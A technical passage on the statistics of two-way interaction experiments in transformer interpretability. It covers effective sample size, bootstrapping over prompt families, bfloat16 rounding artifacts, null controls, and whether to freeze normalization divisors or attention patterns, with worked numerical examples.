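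Estimating s from a pilot sample is therefore better. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size δ, the experimenter needs about (2.8s/δ)² independent prompts. With s = 0.5, that is 196 prompts for an interaction of 0.1 and 784 for one of 0.05. Detecting a three-way interaction takes more prompts because it combines eight cells and has variance 8σ²/n when the cells are independent.

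Walwyn and colleagues recount that in 1935 Jerzy Neyman called two-factor interactions "practically undetectable". Yates replied that only factorial experiments can assess interactions, and that researchers identify them over a series of experiments, not from one. Neyman's objection is weaker for patching, because running another prompt takes little effort, but only if the new prompts are independent cases.

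### Paraphrases and seeds are not new cases

Suppose the 200 prompts consist of 20 templates with ten paraphrases each. If I has a correlation of r between paraphrases of the same template, and each template has m of them, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With r = 0.4, the 200 prompts are worth only about 43 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.035 to 0.076.

Extra seeds can be even less informative. If the forward pass is deterministic, running each prompt ten times gives ten identical values, and counting them as separate cases would divide the standard error by √10 without adding information. If the output is sampled text, more samples reduce the noise for the prompts in the dataset but do not show what happens on other prompts.

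A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. To account for related prompts, it has to resample whole families:

1. Put prompts that share a template or source text in the same family.
2. Calculate I for each prompt, averaging over any repeated generations first.
3. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original dataset. Keep all the prompts in each one, and all four cells for each prompt.
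4. Recalculate the average I from this sample. In a sweep, use the same draw for every layer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of analysis to test how AI agents respond to safety information. The two scenarios in each of their 300 pairs differ in one safety-relevant fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. In a 2×2 experiment, they varied how the prompt framed the decision and which actions were available. They resampled whole pairs 100,000 times, keeping each pair's repeated generations together. For the main benchmark, they also resampled 43 families of templates and repeated the analysis with one family left out at a time. Leaving out families is useful because it shows whether a single template produces the result.

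Each training seed produces a different model, so seeds matter when the claim is about a training method and not just one trained network. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* used three training seeds for each task and treated the seed as the outermost unit of replication. It also required its planned comparisons to come out in the same direction for all three seeds.

Without repeated runs, an experimenter can estimate the noise from the spread of interactions across layers or pairs of components, but only by assuming that most of the true interactions are zero. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, made the equivalent assumption in a factorial study of five changes to a small language model and its training. The spread of the effects implied a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs, but repeating the runs with new seeds gave 0.0036. Much of the spread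 therefore came from real effects, and the three largest interactions kept their signs with the second seed.

### Unstable circuits

Many experimenters first search for important components, then choose their two interventions from the results, and that search has its own uncertainty. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured exact patching effects for the connections between components of GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

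They then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit in each new dataset. Across three models and three tasks, two circuits shared an average of 56% of the connections found in either. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 80%. A circuit that survives paraphrasing may therefore still change with a new sample of prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 80% across at least 100 resamples.

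Circuits can be less stable than the effects used to find them because a small change in a score can move a connection across the cutoff. If an experimenter uses a discovered circuit as one factor, the standard error of I is calculated as if that circuit were fixed, so it leaves out this uncertainty. Repeating the search in each bootstrap sample would include it. At a minimum, the experimenter should choose the components on one set of prompts and measure I on another. Otherwise, the largest interaction among the pairs searched will tend to look stronger than it is.

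### Averages that hide opposite interactions

If the interaction I is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average is zero. A large sample then correctly gives a narrow interval around zero, even though the interventions interact on every prompt.

The standard deviation across prompts distinguishes an interaction that is small on most prompts from one whose positive and negative values cancel in the average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that one backup head in GPT-2 small has an average interaction of 0.002 ± 0.005 with the rest of the model. With 1,000 prompt pairs, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.08 logits, so large interactions must be rare. The denoising effect of another head averages −0.021 ± 0.020, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.32. This average is probably small because the head helps on some prompts and hurts on others. For 22 of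 the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect exceeded the absolute value of its mean.

An experimenter can report the spread of I, the share of prompts with each sign, and the average of I². With sampled text, noise inflates the average of I² because squared errors cannot cancel. To avoid this, the experimenter can estimate I twice for each prompt from separate sets of samples, multiply the two estimates, and average the products across prompts. If the sign of I seems to depend on a property of the prompts, the experimenter should test that pattern on a new set of prompts.

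### Why estimated vectors are too long

The length of an averaged interaction vector has a similar bias. Suppose the true average D is zero. Sampling error leaves some entries of the estimate slightly positive and others slightly negative, but calculating the length squares them all. In general,

expected squared length = true squared length + (sum of the entries' variances)/n.

If each of the 768 entries of D in GPT-2 small has a standard deviation of 0.5 across 200 independent prompts, the last term is 768 × 0.25/200 = 0.96. The estimated length will then be about 0.98 when the true length is 0, and about 1.4 when it is 1. The bias can also change with depth. The entries may vary more in later layers because the residual stream grows, and the estimated interaction would then grow even if the true one did not.

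An experimenter can remove the bias by splitting the prompt families at random into two halves, averaging D within each half, and taking the dot product of the two averages. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the dot product equals the true squared length on average. In the example with no interaction, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07, assuming that the entries are uncorrelated. Averaging over many random splits makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Some estimates will be negative, and changing them to zero would bring back part of the bias.

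The corrected value measures only the part of D shared across prompts. The average length of the individual prompts' vectors measures how much interaction occurs, regardless of direction. If this average is large but the corrected value is near zero, the interactions point in different directions on different prompts.

### Rounding errors

Researchers often run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits. Between 64 and 128, the numbers it can represent are 0.5 apart. The table shows how rounding to these numbers can change four perfectly additive values.

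| | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100.0 | 100.2 | 100.2 | 100.4 | 0 |
| Rounded to bfloat16 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.5 | 0.5 |

Each rounded value can be off by 0.25, so the interaction I can be off by 1. In float32, the standard 32-bit format, adjacent numbers in this range are less than 0.00001 apart.

The small language model Pythia-70M is an extreme case of rounding error. Its logits share a large offset that has no effect on the probabilities. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a median logit of 1,061. Near that value, bfloat16 numbers are 8 apart, but the top two logits differ by a median of only 0.73. Running the model in bfloat16 raised its prediction loss from 4.55 to 6.68. Storing the weights in bfloat16 but calculating in float32 gave a loss of 4.56, so the increase came from calculating in bfloat16.

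Rounding error can also produce a consistent result that is easy to mistake for a real effect. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* measured how much interaction each layer creates in merged models, a quantity similar to the fresh interaction described earlier. In bfloat16, the total was nearly the same for every pair of tasks and type of prompt. In float32, the layers' values shrank to 14–23% of their bfloat16 size, their directions changed almost completely, and the totals differed by a factor of up to 3.4. The bfloat16 totals had been so uniform because they were mostly rounding error, which does not depend on the task.

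The four cells should also use the same hardware, software and batch size (the number of prompts processed together). These settings can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) found that changing only the batch size in bfloat16 moved activations by about 1% of their length. PyTorch's deterministic setting does not prevent this. If the four runs had independent errors that made any two differ by this much, the error in D would be about 1.4% of the length of the residual stream. In float32, activations at the end of the prompt were almost always bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes for two of the three models, and nearly so for the third.

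Switching between implementations of attention can also create a false interaction. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares a textbook version with "fused" versions, which do not round the attention weights partway through. Their logits agree to within 0.0001 in float32 but not in bfloat16. If an experimenter uses the textbook version only in the three patched runs, and it shifts each output by c, the shift adds c − c − c = −c to I even if the patches do nothing.

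Generating text can magnify tiny numerical differences. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the 20th token, 25% of the pairs of runs had different tokens. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one reasoning model on a mathematics test with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Although the model always chose its most probable token, the standard deviation of its accuracy across these combinations was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16, compared with zero in float32. In a 2×2 experiment, measuring the logits of a fixed continuation is therefore safer than letting each cell generate its own.

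*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) uses a quick check that divides each difference between activations by the rounding error expected at that activation's size. A ratio of 1 or less is consistent with rounding. A higher ratio can still come from rounding, because errors from earlier layers can accumulate. The experimenter should therefore also rerun a subset of prompts in float32 and compare I prompt by prompt. Converting saved bfloat16 activations to float32 is not a substitute, because it does not restore the lost digits. If memory is limited, Yuan and colleagues' method of storing weights in 16 bits and calculating in float32 is a good compromise.

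### Null controls and the noise floor

The noise floor is the size of the interaction estimated when no true interaction exists. Null controls measure it by running the whole procedure on such cases.

A sham patch replaces an activation with the value it already has. If both patches are shams, all four runs should be identical. If only one is a sham, the interaction *I* should be exactly zero. Any other result points to a mistake in the code or a numerical difference between the runs. *Reading the Gate* includes a similar test, in which four runs with identical settings must agree bit for bit. But sham patches cannot measure sampling error, because the interaction they produce is zero on every prompt.

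An inert intervention changes an activation that cannot affect the output. For example, after the last layer, the vector at "Spain" has no path to the prediction at "is". Patching it alongside any other intervention should give I = 0. In a readout sweep, D should also be zero at every position before the later of the two patches. Sengupta used a similar test to find a faulty normalization routine that let each position use information from the next token. The error occurred only at certain vector sizes, so tests on smaller models had missed it. Controls should therefore run on the model used in the experiment.

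A random vector of the same length as the real intervention is a useful comparison but not a null control, because it can interact with the other intervention through any nonlinearity, including normalization. Its true I may therefore be nonzero.

The third kind of control is a network that is additive by construction. Most programs compiled with Tracr are suitable, but some contain real interactions. A simpler option is to run two copies of the model, apply one intervention to each, and add their logit differences. The sum has no interaction whatever happens inside the copies, so a nonzero I would indicate an error in the analysis, such as an unintended conversion to probabilities. A function with a known interaction is also worth testing, because faulty code that always returns zero would pass every null control.

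Random sign flips can estimate the part of the noise floor that comes from sampling. Each repetition multiplies all the interaction vectors in a prompt family by +1 or −1, chosen at random for each family, then recalculates the average vector and records its length. Thousands of repetitions give the lengths that would arise if the true average were zero and the vectors were equally likely to point either way. The 95th percentile of these lengths is a reasonable floor for a single layer, but testing many layers requires a stricter one. Each layer needs its own floor because the size of the vectors changes with depth.

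*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2024) instead removes noise before calculating interactions. It subtracts a learned correction from each output, limited to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the complete input and a fully masked one. This gives cleaner results, but the correction could remove a real interaction of that size. For detecting weak interactions, it is safer to leave the outputs unchanged and compare the estimated interactions with a measured noise floor.

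## Should normalization statistics be frozen or recomputed?

Attention and the MLP both read the residual stream through a normalization step, which divides the vector by a number calculated from the vector itself. Two patches at the same position both change this divisor, so each can alter the other's effect even if nothing else in the network combines them. The experimenter can let the network recompute the divisor in each of the four cells, which measures the interaction in the real network, or store the divisor from one run and reuse it in all four, which removes this one path. It is best to do both, because the difference between the two results shows how much of the interaction I depends on normalization.

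### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and the Jacobian

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a vector x with d entries,

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ is the mean of the entries and σ = √(variance of the entries + ε). The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean:

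N(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε).

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) splits LayerNorm into a fixed linear map, a constant shift and the factor 1/σ. Software can merge the map and the shift into the weights applied to LayerNorm's output, but 1/σ depends on the input. Freezing normalization therefore requires freezing only σ, not the mean. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in a diffusion model, stores each LayerNorm's denominator and recomputes the mean.

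The Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, gives the response to a small change in x. For RMSNorm, Khemais writes it as

J = ρ diag(γ) (Id − (ρ²/d) x xᵀ),

where ρ is 1 over the divisor, diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal, and Id is the identity matrix. A change perpendicular to x is multiplied by ρ and γ, so the same patch has less effect on a longer stream. A change along x has almost no effect, because it raises the vector and its divisor in the same proportion.

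The length of the residual stream vector can differ greatly between positions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. Adding a fixed vector at the first position therefore moves the normalized vector only about a tenth as far as adding it elsewhere.

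An interaction depends on how J itself changes as the stream moves. Khemais derives this second derivative too, and proves that its size is at most 6ρ²/√d times the largest absolute entry of γ. Combining this with the earlier curvature bound gives a useful rule. If every entry of γ is 1, the four-cell contrast of the normalized vector, as a fraction of that vector's usual length, is at most

6 × (‖δ₁‖/L) × (‖δ₂‖/L),

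where δ₁ and δ₂ are the added vectors and L is the shortest length of the stream on the parallelogram. Two patches that are each 1% as long as the stream can create an interaction of at most 0.06% in this step. Patches about as long as the stream get no useful guarantee. In five small transformers, the bound on the second derivative was 13 to 16 times the largest value that Khemais sampled, so typical interactions are probably well below the limit.

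### Two additions and one divisor

As a constructed example, suppose the output is the stream's component along some readout direction, such as the one that separates "Paris" from "Rome", divided by the stream's length. (RMSNorm divides by the length over √d, which would multiply every output below by √d.) The stream starts with a squared length of 100 and a readout component of 2. Intervention A adds 3 along the readout direction. Intervention B adds a vector of length 10 perpendicular to both the stream and the readout direction.

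| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout component | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Squared length | 100 | 121 | 200 | 221 | 0 |
| Output, divisor recomputed | 0.200 | 0.455 | 0.141 | 0.336 | −0.060 |
| Output, divisor frozen at 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

B writes nothing in the readout direction, but it increases the residual stream's norm, which reduces A's effect from 0.255 to 0.195. With the normalization divisor frozen, B has no effect and the interaction disappears.

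A gradient-based estimate would miss this because the second derivative of the output along A and B is exactly zero at the starting point and becomes nonzero only once B has some strength.

Normalization can even produce a crossover, the kind of interaction that no rescaling of the output can remove. If the starting component is changed to −2 and A adds 4, the outputs are −0.200 with neither, 0.200 with A, −0.141 with B and 0.141 with both, so I = −0.117. B only shrinks the output towards zero, but this raises the output when A is absent and lowers it when A is present. An experimenter who finds a crossover in logit difference should therefore check whether the logit difference changes sign, because if it does, the divisor could be responsible.

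Recomputing the divisor can also hide an interaction. In the original example, suppose an earlier layer combines A and B and adds 1.04 to the readout component in the joint run only. I is +0.104 with the divisor frozen but almost exactly zero with it recomputed, because the divisor's effect cancels the earlier layer's. A recomputed I of zero is therefore weak evidence that the layers process two changes separately.

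### Why the position matters

Normalization computes a separate divisor for each position. If one patch is at "capital" and the other is at "Spain", each initially changes only its own position's divisor. The two can't interact through a shared divisor until attention copies both changes into the same position, such as "is".

Two patches at the same position share a divisor from the very next layer, so normalization alone can make the first-interaction depth very shallow.

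The last normalization step comes just before the unembedding, so the interaction vector D, measured on the residual stream, doesn't include its effect. In the table above, D is zero because the two changes add, but I is −0.060. A readout sweep can therefore show no interaction after the last layer even when there is one in the logits. Comparing the two takes little compute and can reveal an interaction that arises in the final normalization.

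### What each choice asks

Recomputing the normalization statistics tests whether two interventions interact in the network as it actually runs, while freezing them tests whether the interventions would still interact if changes in the length of the residual stream vector had no effect.

The argument for freezing is that any two patches that change the length of the same vector can interact through the divisor, whatever information they carry. Baroni and colleagues point out that the divisor lets each component affect almost every later one. These interactions resemble "global" epistasis in genetics, and someone looking for the layer that matches Alice's tag to France's may not want to count them.

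The argument for recomputing the statistics is that normalization can perform nonlinear computation. Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm* treats it as an activation function and trains small networks with no other nonlinearity. One of them, three units wide, separates two interlocking spirals. Shifting a vector before normalizing it can also approximate an absolute value, which could separate extreme temperatures from ordinary ones. These are toy networks, so they don't show how much large language models rely on normalization for computation.

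Normalization usually keeps the vectors that attention and the MLP receive at roughly the same length, but freezing its statistics removes that guarantee. In the example, the joint run has a stream of length 14.9 and a frozen divisor of 10, so the normalized vector is 49% longer than usual. An MLP may respond to such an input in a way it never does on text, and that response can create an interaction of its own. The difference between the recomputed and frozen values of I is therefore the part that depends on normalization, including everything later layers do in response, and not the size of one isolated mechanism.

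### Common mistakes

The most serious mistake is freezing the divisor in some cells but not others. In the example, this changes the sign of I:

| Cells with the divisor frozen at 10 | I |
|---|---|
| None | −0.060 |
| All four | 0 |
| Joint run only | +0.104 |
| The two single runs only | −0.164 |

The last two values don't describe any single network, because each combines cells from different networks. Storing each cell's own divisor and replaying it in that cell is a harmless mistake, but it gives the same result as recomputing.

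The experimenter must also decide which cell supplies the divisor. In the example, the divisor is 10 in the base run and 14.9 in the joint run. Using the joint run's divisor leaves I at zero but reduces A's effect from 0.300 to 0.202. If an earlier layer had created an interaction of 1 in the readout component, the measured interaction would be 0.100 with the base run's divisor and 0.067 with the joint run's. The choice matters more inside the network, because the divisor scales the input to each MLP unit. The base run is the natural source, since replaying its divisors leaves Y00 unchanged. Repeating the analysis with the joint run's divisors shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

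Each prompt and position needs its own stored value. Using a single average for the whole dataset changes the model much more. When Baroni and colleagues replaced every LayerNorm divisor with a constant at once, performance broke down irreparably, and they had to remove the normalization steps gradually with further training.

If only the final normalization is frozen, the others can still create interactions. GPT-2 small has 25 normalization steps, two in each of its 12 layers and one before the unembedding. The small transformers on which Khemais measured interactions between layers have no final normalization, so the large cross-layer remainders reported earlier cannot come from that step, but they could come partly from the RMSNorm steps inside the layers.

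A patch can also be applied before or after a normalization step. If it is applied before, it changes the residual stream and therefore the divisor. A patch applied after the step changes only the input to the attention or MLP block that receives the normalized vector, not the divisor or the rest of the stream. Moving a patch from before the step to after it is not equivalent to freezing the statistics, because the move changes which components receive the patch as well as how the patch is normalized.

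### A steering vector that normalization weakened

The last of these choices made a large difference in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector at a time to improve a model's mathematical reasoning, keeping all other weights fixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors worked about equally well at most layers, but two layers were exceptions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

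| Layer whose output received the vector | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 22 | 35.5 |
| 23 | 20.9 |
| 24 | 21.1 |
| 25 | 38.2 |

Sinii and colleagues looked for the cause by training vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Accuracy largely recovered when they inserted the vector after layer 25's input normalization. They conclude that this normalization limits the vector's effect.

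The Jacobian suggests three possible reasons. The stream might be so long that the vector makes little difference, the vector might point along the stream, or γ might be small in the entries that matter. Freezing the divisor would help only in the second case, because a long stream has a large stored divisor and freezing doesn't change γ. This experiment had only one intervention, so it doesn't measure interactions directly, but it shows how a normalization step can make a sweep dip at particular layers even when those layers contain the relevant information.

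### How far cached statistics miss

A head's direct effect is its contribution to the logits, excluding any effect through later components. Researchers often estimate it by dividing the head's output by a stored normalization divisor and projecting the result onto the unembedding. The exact calculation subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputes the last normalization. Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token.

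| Version of GPT-2 small | Average error of the cached estimate |
|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.85% |
| Fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm | 0% |

The error is the average absolute difference between the estimates, as a percentage of the average absolute direct effect. The 95% interval for the original model runs from 30% to 66%, which is too wide to support an estimate more precise than "about half". The error in the last row is zero by design because the final step of that model is linear.

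Baroni and colleagues built the models without LayerNorm by replacing one divisor at a time with a constant and fine-tuning the model between replacements. Predictive accuracy fell slightly. GPT-2 small without LayerNorm reached a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.01 for a copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

Gradient-based estimates of patching effects did not improve in these models. The test used 480 prompts from the task about John and Mary and patched the residual stream before each layer. Removing LayerNorm increased the error by 0.026 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the errors mostly come from the model's other nonlinearities.

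Freezing normalization statistics in a 2×2 experiment is not necessarily harmless, since a frozen divisor can misstate a single head's direct effect by half. It also may not remove most interactions, because attention and the MLPs make patching effects nonlinear even in a model without LayerNorm. Neither of the tests behind these results measured an interaction between two interventions.

Another option is to run the 2×2 experiment on a model without LayerNorm, where any interaction must come from attention or the MLPs. Unlike a model whose statistics are frozen only for the experiment, this one has been trained to work with constant divisors. However, it is a different network. Its internals are similar to the original's, but Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using it as a substitute.

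One difference they found is relevant to intervention B in the worked example. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Such a neuron can lengthen the residual stream, which increases the LayerNorm divisor and brings all the logits closer together, making the model less certain. Ablating the top three one at a time increased the prediction loss in GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident. Freezing the divisor would therefore remove the effect the experimenter wants to study.

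### Normalization and self-repair

Ablating a component often does less damage than its direct effect suggests, because later parts of the network compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that some of it comes from normalization. For a head in the last layer whose output goes straight to the final normalization,

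change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect,

where S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. If the ablation shortens the stream, S/S′ is above 1 and the remaining logits grow. A ratio of 1.02 sounds trivial, but if two tokens' logits are 10 apart, it widens the gap by 0.2.

They tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens, out of over a million, where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. This is probably because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream when several components favour the same token. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer could even raise the correct token's logit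 when that head had been supporting the token.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across several models, normalization compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough indication. To calculate it, they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, and they note that the figure could partly reflect normalization compensating for more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

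The same mechanism can make two heads look redundant. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and a readout component of 6, and two heads each contribute 2 of those 6 units and nothing else. The output is 0.600 with both heads, 0.447 with either one ablated, and 0.243 with both ablated, so I = −0.052. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses, as it would if each head backed up the other, even though neither responds to the other. Two such heads have a negative I as long as the component stays positive, because each further unit removed is a larger share of what is left.

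This makes frozen runs especially useful for testing claims about backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) ablated each candidate head in GPT-2 small twice, once with three name-copying heads intact and once with those three also ablated. They ranked the candidates by how much the size of their effect grew. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941. This probability rose to 0.983 when they repeated the ablations with the divisors frozen at their values from the intact run.

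The known backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Normalization had been adding a general increase that made unrelated heads look slightly like backups. The comparison supports the claim that the backups respond to the missing heads, but it also suggests that about a fifth of their measured growth depended on normalization.

Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm during ablations, to keep the model closer to its normal states. Freezing prevents a change in length from amplifying the other logits, but it can also give later layers inputs of unusual length, as the worked example showed.

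### Freezing attention patterns

An experimenter can similarly freeze the attention pattern, which is the weights a head gives to each position. Attention is then a weighted sum of the normalized vectors, which is linear if the divisors are frozen too. *DifFRACT* stores the attention weights but recomputes the values that attention copies, so changes still travel between positions.

This removes more than freezing normalization does. An attention weight depends on the product of a query from one position and a key from another, so it creates the same kind of interaction as x × y. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The model answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they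 don't match. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to no.

In a 2×2 experiment on the colour and the fruit, this matching could be the main source of I. Freezing the attention patterns would keep the heads attending to the same positions as in the base run, and much of the interaction could vanish. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem in their earlier work, which froze the patterns to make interactions between features linear. For many prompts, the resulting graphs showed what a head copied but not why it attended to that position, which was the crux of the computation.

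Freezing attention patterns can also expose compensation. In one experiment on the same model, the researchers had to alter between 3% and 10% of the heads to stop it from repeating a name. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that unaltered heads normally compensate by attending to the name themselves, but left a closer study of this for future work.

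Combining the two kinds of freezing gives four versions of the experiment. The table lists the steps that can still create an interaction in each version, assuming that the patches add fixed vectors and the output is a logit difference.

| | Divisors recomputed | Divisors frozen |
|---|---|---|
| **Patterns recomputed** | Normalization, attention patterns, MLPs | Attention patterns, MLPs |
| **Patterns frozen** | Normalization, MLPs | MLPs only |

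### Running both versions

1. Run the base prompt. Save the output, the divisor at every normalization step and position, and every head's attention pattern.
2. Run the three patched cells normally and calculate I.
3. Replay the base run with its saved divisors. The output should match Y00 up to rounding error, and any larger gap points to a mistake in the code.
4. Run the three patched cells with the same saved divisors and calculate I again. Subtract this from the normal I to get the part that depends on normalization.
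5. Repeat steps 2 and 4 with the saved attention patterns.

Every version should use the same patches, with donor activations from unfrozen runs. The full set takes twelve patched runs instead of three. An intervention sweep of GPT-2 small would take 144 patched runs, so it may be better to run the normal sweep first and add the frozen versions only at the layers where I changes.

Suppose I is 0.40 normally, 0.25 with the divisors frozen, 0.30 with the attention patterns frozen and 0.10 with both frozen. Normalization then accounts for 0.15 when attention is free to change and 0.20 when attention is frozen. The two amounts differ because the changed divisors also affect the attention patterns. The four values form a 2×2 result with the two kinds of freezing as factors. A report should give all four, because no single way of dividing the 0.40 between normalization and attention is correct.

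The experimenter should calculate the normalization-dependent part for each prompt and then average, as with I. The result can be negative or larger than I, so a statement such as "normalization explains 40% of the interaction" can mislead.

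## How is the depth of first interaction read off?

A readout sweep gives an interaction vector D at every layer, but finding a useful depth of first interaction also requires a threshold for the size of D. In exact arithmetic, D is usually nonzero at the earliest layer the architecture allows, because almost any component that receives both changes responds to them slightly nonlinearly. Different thresholds can give very different layers.

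### Four rules and four answers

The following invented numbers describe an eight-layer network in which both interventions take place before layer 1. The interaction is the component of D along the direction that separates two possible answers, measured in logits and averaged over a sample of prompts. The last column is the fresh interaction, the part each layer creates from additive inputs.

| Layer | Interaction | 95% interval | Fresh interaction |
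|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.84 to 1.06 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.13 | 0.01 |

Four reasonable rules pick four different layers:

| Rule | Layer |
|---|---|
| First layer above the noise floor | 2 |
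| First of three consecutive layers whose whole interval is above 0.20 | 5 |
| First layer to reach half of the maximum | 6 |
| Layer with the largest fresh interaction | 7 |

Sampling is the only source of noise in this example, so an estimate is above the noise floor when its interval excludes zero. Even a very small interaction can pass this test. Layer 2 passes with an interaction of 0.06 logits, which would move a probability of 50% to only 51.5%.

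**Smallest effect of interest.** A cutoff of 0.20 logits corresponds to a change in probability from 50% to 55%. Minor (2026), in *Comparing effect latencies in the visual world paradigm*, used the same cutoff to study how to measure when listeners start looking at the picture that a sentence describes. The usual rule takes the start to be the first of five consecutive time bins with a statistically significant effect. Minor tested a version that also required at least 55% of looks to go to the right picture. In simulations where one group was 200 milliseconds slower, several tests with this cutoff detected the difference at least 80% of the time with 36 people per group, whereas tests without it needed 48.

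Requiring consecutive layers excludes layer 3, where the interaction passes 0.20 but the next layer removes more than half of it. Such removal can happen in trained networks, where Cheng and colleagues found that the share of a layer's interactions missing from the final layer usually rises and then falls with depth. But a rule from time series may need adjusting for a network with few layers. Minor had 40 time bins, while the table has only four layers from layer 5 onwards, so requiring five consecutive layers would find no onset. Consecutive layers also only weakly confirm one another, because the residual stream carries chance fluctuations forward.

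One rule is to choose the first layer where the interaction reaches **half of its maximum**. *Concurrent selection of internal goals and external sensations during visual search* used this rule to measure when small eye movements begin to favour one side. Doubling every estimate leaves the answer unchanged, which helps when comparing tasks with interactions of different strengths. However, the answer depends on later layers. If the interaction at layer 8 were 1.20 instead of 1.00, the chosen layer would move from 6 to 7, although nothing had changed in the first seven layers.

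**Largest fresh interaction.** This rule picks layer 7, which combines the changes the most, but it doesn't show which layer combined them first. It also relies on the largest of eight noisy estimates, so the chosen layer can change with a new sample of prompts.

A threshold set relative to other interactions at the same layer is a poor way to find the layer where an interaction first appears. Cheng and colleagues count an interaction as salient if its strength is more than 5% of the strongest one at that layer. This works for their comparison of many interactions, but the strongest interaction always counts as salient, even at a layer where all of them are negligible.

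For most purposes, the best main rule is to take the first of two or three consecutive layers where the interaction is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest. The experimenter should fix both numbers before seeing the curve, and publish the whole curve so that readers can apply other rules.

### Why raw lengths mislead

The table measures D along a single direction in logits, which avoids the problem of comparing lengths across layers. An experimenter who does not know which direction matters will want to use the length of D, but the residual stream grows with depth, so the same length tends to have less influence at a later layer. Because of normalization, an interaction vector of length 5 in a stream of length 50 has about the same influence as one of length 10 in a stream of length 100.

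Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by using the interaction's share of the variance across prompts. The version for a 2×2 experiment takes a short calculation, which is not in their paper. Let M₁ and M₂ be the main-effect vectors, each the average of one intervention's two simple effects on the stream. Every cell is then

h = mean ± M₁/2 ± M₂/2 ± D/4,

where the first two signs are positive if that intervention is on, and the third is their product. The cross terms cancel when the squared distances from the mean are averaged over the four cells, leaving

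variance = ‖M₁‖²/4 + ‖M₂‖²/4 + ‖D‖²/16.

The interaction's share of this is

share = ‖D‖² / (4‖M₁‖² + 4‖M₂‖² + ‖D‖²).

The share is 0 for an additive network, 1/3 for an AND gate and 1 for XOR. If the length of D grows from 2 to 6 between two layers while each main effect grows from 5 to 20, D's share falls from 2.0% to 1.1% even though its length has tripled.

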